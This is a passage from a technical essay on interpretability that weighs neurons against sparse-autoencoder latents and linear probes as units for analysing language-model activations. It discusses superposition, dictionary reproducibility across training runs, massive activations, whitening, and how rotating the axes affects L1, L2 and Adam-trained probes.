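| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Removing a channel from the weights also selectively disabled the corresponding activations. So at least some neurons consist of parts that can be named and removed separately, and for those neurons, the whole neuron isn't the smallest useful unit. But more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the test. The comparison is also a little unfair to the SAEs, which were trained to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to take neurons apart.

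The size of a neuron's activation can also separate meanings. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept were consistently polysemantic, but different concepts tended to produce activations in different ranges, with little overlap. Changing a neuron only when its activation was in one concept's range did much less damage to other concepts than switching the neuron off.

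Using separate activation ranges for separate meanings works best if a neuron has few meanings, because one number line doesn't have room for hundreds of ranges. It also limits linear probes. Suppose activations around 2 mean French and activations around 5 mean sport. A linear probe on this neuron alone can detect sport with a threshold of about 3.5, but it can't separate French from both inactivity and sport, because that takes two thresholds.

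### Training a model to use its axes

Training can also concentrate concepts in single units. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training language models similar to GPT-2 while forcing the vast majority of their weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

A strict limit on nonzero weights gives even the residual stream a privileged basis. A row of weights (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate of the stream. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the equivalent row is (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero weights instead of one. In a large model, one connection could become thousands. Training under this limit therefore favors putting a feature on a single axis if several layers use it.

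One of the resulting circuits closes a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. It uses five residual-stream coordinates, two MLP neurons, and two channels in an attention layer (one query-key and one value). The model first represents single and double quotes on separate coordinates. The two neurons turn these into one signal for the presence of a quote and another for its type. Attention then uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections.

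At a fixed size, models with more zeros were easier to interpret but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but they are inefficient to train, and the ones OpenAI has built are far smaller than frontier models. Much of what they compute remains unexplained. The experiment shows that meaningful axes are possible if training rewards them, but it doesn't show how meaningful the axes of ordinary models are.

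### Are networks "already clean"?

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that ordinary models are already close to this ideal. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were unexplained.

The argument started with vision models. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds.

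Cammarata also rejects a famous example of superposition, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. The network seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons to store it for later use, but according to the essay, no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata attributes most of the seemingly arbitrary mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect neighboring cases too. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

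The 90% figure is hard to interpret. Cammarata concedes that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. Counting poles separately also makes neurons look more monosemantic. A neuron that is positive for "it" and negative for Russian nouns could count as two monosemantic poles, even though the neuron has two meanings. Even if the case against superposition is right, it doesn't prove that neurons are monosemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, like the rotated axes in the French and sport example.

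*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the most effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

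inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models and asked how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, "dense" models:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
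|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The contrast with the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit is large, but those neurons only have to explain why the model prefers one verb form to another, while the neurons in the table have to preserve nearly all of its predictions. Researchers may well be able to explain a particular choice with a short list of neurons and still have no manageable account of everything the model does with a token.

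The result for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks weaker after a correction. They had left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. It needed only 12% when all the neurons were ranked together. These figures don't show whether each remaining neuron has a single meaning, since a polysemantic neuron can also be inactive most of the time.

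Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason to expect less superposition in neurons than in the residual stream. Compressing features is much more necessary in the stream, Linsefors argues, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also points out that a method for breaking MLP weights into components found fewer active components than neurons. If this argument is right, researchers can use neurons as units without assuming anything about the stream's native axes.

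The case for learned features remains strong where researchers need finer distinctions than neurons provide, because a dictionary can have far more entries than a layer has neurons. In the one-layer model whose median neuron scored 0, a dictionary divided the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a blinded rater found the features much easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that this was a small, old model. The disagreement is then about whether the things a neuron responds to are related. If they are, the neuron already makes sense and a dictionary adds detail, but otherwise the neuron is hard to understand without one.

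The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered the model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

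## What do sparse autoencoders show about the choice of basis?

An SAE learns its own coordinates from a model's activations, so it can pick out directions wherever they lie. Let x be an activation vector with d entries. The encoder computes m latents,

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

and the decoder reconstructs the vector as

x̂ = b + f₁D₁ + f₂D₂ + … + fₘDₘ.

W has one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and each Dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training minimizes the average of

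‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The second term, the L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and stretching every direction to compensate. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest positive latents for each input and sets the others to zero.

### Rotating the input changes nothing

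Suppose we rotate every activation vector by Q. We can turn any SAE for the native axes into one for the rotated axes by replacing W with WQᵀ, b with Qb and each Dᵢ with QDᵢ. The encoder then computes

WQᵀ(Qx − Qb) + c = W(x − b) + c,

so every latent keeps its value on every input. The reconstruction becomes Qx̂, which is exactly as far from Qx as x̂ was from x. Neither the error nor the penalty changes, and the argument works for TopK too. The objective therefore gives the native axes no advantage. Researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, so the axes could still have a slight influence on which of many good solutions training finds.

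We can't rotate the latents themselves, because ReLU and TopK act on each one separately. An SAE with ReLU has the same structure as a ReLU MLP, so its latents are privileged coordinates for the same reason that MLP neurons are. Because the directions have fixed length, we can't rescale the latents either, only reorder them. But this privilege comes from the SAE's architecture, and the language model doesn't necessarily process the directions Dᵢ differently from any others.

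### More directions than dimensions

A basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d directions, and each vector has only one list of coordinates in it. SAEs usually have many times more latents than the space has dimensions, so their dictionaries aren't bases in this strict sense. The same vector can be written as a combination of dictionary directions in infinitely many ways, so a sparsity rule is needed to select one.

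The sparsest description isn't always the one a person would choose. In the French and sport example, an SAE with one latent per native axis reconstructs all four points perfectly. For a French text about sport, both latents equal 2, so the penalty is 4λ. Now add a third latent that points halfway between the axes, and let the encoder compute

f₁ = ReLU(x − y), f₂ = ReLU(y − x), f₃ = ReLU(√2(x + y − 2)).

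This SAE also reconstructs every point perfectly. On the French text about sport, only f₃ is active, at 2.83, so the penalty falls to 2.83λ. The penalty on the other texts stays the same. Training would therefore favor the SAE whose "French" latent is inactive on some French texts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, who surveyed 138 SAE studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), warn against inferring that information is absent because a latent is inactive.

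### Latents against neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. Their main SAE had 4,096 latents. The median interpretability score was 0 for the neurons and 12 for the latents. The blinded rater, a member of the team, scored 412 activation ranges from 162 units. The ranges included weak activations as well as strong ones because polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic if one sees only their strongest examples.

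The team also gave a language model a description of each unit and asked it which tokens the unit would make more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared latents with directions from other methods, including principal component analysis, independent component analysis (which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent) and random choice. The latents got higher automated interpretability scores than the alternatives. Principal and independent components are at a disadvantage because there can be at most d of them, too few to give every feature in superposition its own direction.

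SAE latents are easier to interpret than MLP neurons, even though an SAE has the same structure as an MLP. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the difference. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still hard to interpret.

They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing two features in one neuron therefore improves prediction. An SAE minimizes squared error instead, which doesn't reward mixing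 in this way.

Latents also recurred across training runs more reliably than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start, with its own SAE, and matched each latent in the first SAE to the most correlated latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. Each latent had about eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron, which favors the latents a little but seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

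### Do the learned directions lie along the axes?

The SAE objective doesn't favor the native axes, so any latents that line up with them are evidence about the model. Bricken and colleagues checked this alignment closely for a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. The latent's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 of the 512 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who studied only neurons would have missed the Arabic latent.

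A random direction in 512 dimensions would have about 12 coefficients that large. The latent is more concentrated than a random direction, but far less concentrated than a single neuron. Even this modest concentration may arise simply because some neurons vary much more than others, and an SAE reduces its error most by pointing its latents toward those neurons.

For latents that respond to Hebrew and to base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), the best-matching neurons had correlations of only 0.1 and 0.18. The team picked these latents because their meaning was easy to verify, so the examples don't show how common such weak matches are. The latents also come from an MLP's hidden layer, where the axes are privileged, so they should be more likely to align with individual neurons than latents in the residual stream are to align with its axes.

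A broader test could compute the kurtosis of each direction's d entries, which would be about 3 for a random direction and about d for one exactly along an axis. The test would have to correct for outlier dimensions, because some latents will point along high-variance coordinates regardless of what those coordinates mean.

### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

Interpretable latents would prove that an SAE had found the coordinates a model learned to use only if SAEs trained on untrained models had no such latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise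 in place of each token's embedding, so that a token had a different input each time it appeared.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and then had to use each description to identify the tokens that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest models, the advantage of trained weights was clearer.

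One likely reason is that text is already sparse before a network does anything with it. Suppose x is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … in which most of the zᵢ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives

Rx = z₁Ra₁ + z₂Ra₂ + …,

which has new directions but the same sparse strengths. An SAE can still find a latent for a particular word, although the network has learned nothing about it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

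Defenders of SAEs can point out that the latents themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but in the random models latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Similarly, when Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, and the rest made little sense to them. SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones.

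Bricken and colleagues also argue that because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them, the data alone can't explain why a latent that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic tokens more likely. That seems right, and it makes downstream effects much better evidence than a description that fits the activations. Heap and colleagues say only that high average scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has recovered learned features.

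### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs could recover known directions from artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

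When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK's success also depends on choosing k well. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another artificial experiment in which its recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

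Nobody knows the right directions for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that were partly random. They used the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of which were active at a time. In one version, they froze the decoder at random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations. In another, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they froze a random encoder, so training could change which inputs activated each latent only by adjusting a threshold.

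| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. In a separate test of automated descriptions, the trained SAE scored 0.90, and the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values scored 0.88. In the SAE with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. Szegedy and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, where random directions often had coherent top examples.

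Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs, but in their summary they compare the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each measure, and no single random version did well on all of them. Across several layers, models and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probes and 20 of 30 on editing.

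The most successful version also isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would usually reach only about 0.1. The version with a truly frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and its editing score was far lower than the trained SAE's. Its encoder could still learn what each latent responds to, which may explain why the probe did so well.

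There is still a good argument against relying on these scores, because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will probably correlate with almost any common property. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Even a successful edit doesn't prove that a model normally uses a direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample, adapted here to two coordinates. Suppose the first is 2 for French texts and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every normal text, but later layers would produce French if it were positive. If we copy the component along (0.71, 0.71) from a French text into an English one, the English vector changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model switches to French, although neither coordinate normally affects the output language. An SAE latent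 with this direction would pass the same editing test.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Separate training runs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different dictionaries for the same layer, which suggests that no single dictionary is the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents appeared in both runs. Runs also differed in several layers of three language models, and they differed more for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

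This conflicts less with the earlier recurrence result than it seems to. Bricken and colleagues compared latents by when they are active, in a tiny model with a small dictionary. The median correlation was 0.72, so half the latents had weaker matches than that.

They also observed that larger dictionaries split latents into more specific ones. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64 text, while the one with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. If a model represents a family of related features, two runs could divide that family differently, and both divisions could be reasonable. In that case, a low rate of latents recurring across runs would be evidence against a unique list of features, but it wouldn't show that the individual latents are arbitrary.

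Some evidence supports this reply. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which many latents did not recur, but the subspaces they spanned largely did. The latents that did recur carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

### One direction, many reconstructions

Delisle and Tan found that in several models, the latents that matter most to the model are less reproducible across runs than latents chosen at random. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted two latents from different runs as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run,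 compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

The cause is that massive activations put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. It accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in these layers. Call this direction v, and suppose a token's vector is 100v. One latent that points along v can reconstruct it. So can two latents at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides of it:

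100(0.5v + 0.87u) + 100(0.5v − 0.87u) = 100v.

Here u can be any direction perpendicular to v. Both solutions have zero error and stay well within the limit of 64 active latents, so training a TopK SAE doesn't favor either one. Because there are thousands of dimensions to choose u from, each run ends up with its own set of such latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

Tiles look important because they cancel each other. If we delete one of the two latents, the reconstruction becomes 50v + 87u, which has a large component in a direction absent from the original vector. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the parts of the top 50 latents that lie outside v caused 88–100% of the damage in four models, which supports this explanation. Tiles make up only about 1% of latents, but in the most affected models they fill the top of the ranking.

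The same direction distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. Let w be the share of variance along v. Then

total unexplained = w · (unexplained along v) + (1 − w) · (unexplained elsewhere).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, v accounts for 99.89% of the total variance (w). The SAE reconstructs v almost perfectly but leaves 33% of the other variance unexplained. Because that other variance is only 0.11% of the total, the reported score is still 99.96% of variance explained. An SAE can still be useful outside v. In GPT-2, the SAE left 14% of the variance outside v unexplained, while the best 64 principal components, chosen separately for each token, left 36%.

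#### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's fix, which they call bypass, subtracts each vector's component along v before training, has the SAE reconstruct the rest, and adds the component back afterwards. For an existing SAE, one can instead exclude from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with v is 0.01 or more. The table shows the percentage of latents with a match in another run.

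| Model | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50 without latents near v | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Bypass also lowered the error outside v by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. This is partly because, on tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions near v. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss 44% less with bypass than without.

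The new top latents were also more useful for changing behavior. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the original ranking, but it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively, when the latents near v were left out. In Gemma 2 2B, which has a weaker dominant direction, it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

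Another remedy is an L1 penalty, which penalizes total activation. In the example, that total is 200 with two latents but would be 100 with one. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK objective raised the match rate of GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. For ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the rate was at least 95% in all eight models tested. This probably explains in part why Paulo and Belrose found such SAEs to be more stable.

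Many published dictionaries don't have this problem. Those for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 mostly explain nearly as much of the variance outside v as they do overall, partly because their developers normalized the activations first. The match rate also depends on how the latents are ranked. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive activations with other positive values of that latent instead of zero, the match rate of GPT-2's top 50 was 83% even without bypass, but Pythia-1.4B's was still only 27.5%.

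But bypass doesn't make the whole dictionary reproducible, since the match rate for all latents stayed between 44% and 68%. Better training might raise that rate. These SAEs were trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, while Bricken and colleagues used eight billion activation vectors and found that more data made latents sharper.

A poor dictionary can also have a high match rate. In Pythia-1.4B, a very strong L1 penalty raised the rate for all latents to 93%, but only about eight latents were active at a time, and the dictionary left more than half of the variance outside v unexplained.

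### Whitening the activations first

Whitening is a more general way to stop a few directions from dominating. It replaces each centered vector x with C^(−1/2)x, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, so that every direction has variance 1. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) points out that whitening is standard in classical sparse coding but rare in SAE training.

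Whitening changes how much each direction contributes to an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, and the SAE fails to capture 10% of the variance in each. Without whitening, the first adds 10 to the squared error and the second only 0.1, so training concentrates on the first. After whitening, both have a variance of 1, so each adds 0.1. The drawback is that directions that had almost no variance, some of which may be mostly noise, count as much as any other.

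The effect of whitening depends on the model. Delisle and Tan found that in Qwen, whitening reduced the error outside v by 39.4%, about as much as bypass did with the same number of coefficients, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. Whitening reduced the error outside v by less than 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and slightly increased it in Gemma 2 2B. They also cite *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, which found that whitened SAEs reconstruct activations less faithfully but give better results for probes on a few latents.

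Whitening and bypass are probably similar in Qwen because whitening there mainly shrinks v. To avoid amplifying noise, Delisle and Tan added a constant to every variance before whitening, equal to 0.01% of the variance along v. All the other directions together have only about 0.11% of the total variance, spread over more than 3,500 dimensions, so the constant is much larger than the variance of nearly all of them. Whitening therefore leaves their sizes relative to one another roughly unchanged.

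Whitening the activations doesn't make an SAE depend on the native axes. If we rotate the activations by Q, the whitening matrix becomes QC^(−1/2)Qᵀ, so the whitened vectors are rotated copies of the earlier ones, and the SAE can absorb that rotation as before. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the whitened vectors stay close to the native axes or use the principal components as axes. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation does depend on the axes, so an SAE trained after that rescaling could find different directions if we rotated the activations first.

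## Which probes give different results when the axes are rotated?

A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, but the procedure that fits it may favor some directions. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way never changes its predictions. A probe's penalty, preprocessing and optimizer determine whether it meets this definition.

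### L2 and L1 penalties

A logistic regression probe computes a score w·x + b for each activation vector x and turns the score into a probability. With an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small, training minimizes

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·xᵢ + b) + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the label of example i. Suppose we rotate every activation vector by Q. If we rotate the weights too, every score stays the same, because

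(Qw)·(Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = w·x.

The length of w also stays the same, so Qw does exactly as well on the rotated data as w did on the original data. The best weights for the rotated data are therefore the original best weights, rotated, and the two probes make identical predictions. In the French and sport example, the weights (1, 0) with b = −1 detect French in the native axes, and the weights (0.71, 0.71), which have the same length, detect it in the rotated axes with the same b.

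An L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|), can change when the axes are rotated. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises their L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. In d dimensions, the coordinates of a random unit vector have an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)), so its L1 norm is about √(2d/π), or about 51 for d = 4,096. If a probe's weights lie on a single axis in that many dimensions, a random rotation makes the penalty for the same predictions about 51 times as large, and training will usually settle on different weights.

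But rotating the activations doesn't necessarily make an L1 probe worse. If the best weights already point in a random direction, their L1 norm is about 51 times their length both before and after the rotation. The individual weights change, but the accuracy should stay about the same.

Ng shows how much an L1 penalty can help if the axes line up with the target. If a few inputs are enough to predict the label, L1 logistic regression needs a number of training examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotationally invariant method, there is a problem in which only one input matters but the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

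The proof starts from the known result that some linear classification problems in n dimensions require on the order of n examples. Ng rotates such a problem until the direction that determines the label lies along the first axis. The label now depends on only one coordinate, but a rotationally invariant method can't take advantage of this. It makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it still needs just as many examples.

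In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L2 method's error quickly approached 50% as the number of inputs rose to 1,000, while the L1 method's error stayed very low. Probes also often have few examples and thousands of coordinates. But the L1 advantage depends on a few coordinates carrying most of the information, and the result for invariant methods describes a worst case. An L2 probe can still learn from few examples if the gap between the classes is wide compared with the overall spread of the data.

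### Changes of scale

The scale of a coordinate can also be arbitrary. We can rescale a ReLU neuron without changing what the network computes, and a residual-stream coordinate has a different scale before and after a normalization layer's gain. An L2 probe does depend on scale. If the French coordinate were 0.2 for French texts instead of 2, the probe would need a weight ten times as large, and the penalty on that weight would be 100 times as large.

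Rotating or rescaling the axes doesn't change how well a linear probe can perform without a penalty. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that invertible linear maps and shifts preserve how well a flat boundary can separate two groups of points. But if there are fewer examples than coordinates, infinitely many boundaries usually separate the training data perfectly, and the optimizer determines which one the probe learns.

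A difference-of-means probe uses μ₁ − μ₀ as its weights, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activation vectors of the two classes. Rotating the data rotates both averages, so the predictions don't change. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 changes the predictions, because the coordinate's weight and input both grow tenfold and their product grows 100-fold.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this by dividing out the covariance matrix C of the activations within each class. Its weights are C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). If an invertible matrix A turns each x into Ax, then C becomes ACAᵀ, and the score is

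(A(μ₁ − μ₀))ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Ax) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀC⁻¹x,

which no longer contains A. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) gives the same proof for the similarity of whitened vectors. It adds that the terms researchers include for numerical stability slightly break the invariance. The usual choice is to add a small constant to every variance, which replaces C with C + εI. This preserves the invariance to rotation, since QIQᵀ = I, but not to rescaling. With fewer examples than coordinates, C has no inverse and LDA needs some such term.

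Standardization divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of scale, but it makes an otherwise rotation-invariant L2 probe depend on the axes. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. Standardizing gives both a variance of 1. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5, so standardizing divides them by the same number and the variances along the original two directions still differ by a factor of 100. An L2 probe can therefore give different results in the two cases, although most people would simply call it a linear probe in both.

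Decision trees can give different results when the axes are rotated, because they usually split on one coordinate at a time. Rescaling a coordinate has no such effect, since the threshold can be rescaled to match. In the French and sport example, a tree needs one split to detect French in the native axes and two after rotation. In thousands of dimensions, approximating a diagonal boundary can take a huge number of splits.

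### Probes trained with Adam

Suppose the training set has only two activation vectors, (2, 1) for a French text and (−2, −1) for an English one. The probe has no offset, and its weights start at zero. The gradient always lies along (2, 1), so plain gradient descent gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. Adam rescales each coordinate's step and gives both the same weight.

After the usual 45-degree rotation, the French vector is (0.71, 2.12), and Adam again gives both coordinates equal weight. In the native axes, those weights correspond to (1, 0), so the probe ignores the second native coordinate. For a new text with native coordinates (1, −1.5), the probe trained in the native axes gives the label English, while the one trained in the rotated axes gives French.

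The same thing happens more generally when a linear boundary can separate the classes. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, cite proofs that gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest ordinary margin, while Adam, with a suitable learning rate, approaches the one with the largest L∞ margin, which is the widest gap a probe can achieve if no single weight may exceed a fixed size. Because this limit applies to each weight separately, giving weight to a slightly useful coordinate leaves no less for the others. Adam therefore tends to spread weight over many coordinates, while an L1 penalty concentrates it on a few, but the results of both depend on the axes.

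With an L2 penalty in the loss, the probe has only one best solution. If training continues until it reaches that solution, Adam and gradient descent give the same result, and rotating the axes doesn't change the probe's predictions. Early stopping removes this guarantee. AdamW can also remove it, because its weight decay isn't equivalent to an L2 penalty in the loss. Work cited by DePavia and colleagues links this weight decay to a limit on the largest weight instead.

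Rotating the axes may have little effect on the accuracy of linear probes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained networks less well after a random rotation of all their parameters. Rotating only the weights that feed into each output neuron caused no significant loss, and GPT-2 improved slightly. A linear probe with one output is a single neuron, so rotating its input is the same kind of rotation. However, the experiment measured how well whole networks trained, not how well probes did. Two equally accurate probes can also point in different directions.

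Probes with a hidden layer may be more sensitive to rotation. DePavia and colleagues trained a small ReLU network with Adam to separate two classes of points in a plane, and it learned a curved boundary close to the ideal one. When they rotated the data by less than six degrees, the network trained with Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one gradient descent found. Vasudeva and colleagues had designed this task to show a difference between Adam and gradient descent, so we can't tell from this result how often rotation affects real probes.

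*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that an optimizer can be made rotationally invariant by using one average of squared gradients for all weights instead of a separate one for each. In the paper's main test, which was to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, moving gradually from separate averages to a shared one reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.201. The axes in that test belonged to the hidden dimension between two factor matrices. A low-rank probe also has such a hidden dimension, so it can depend on the arbitrary axes of that dimension as well as those of the activations.

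The table shows which methods keep the same predictions after a rotation or a positive rescaling of individual coordinates. Except in the last row, it assumes that training finds the unique best solution.

| Method | Same after rotation? | Same after rescaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe with an L2 penalty | Yes | No |
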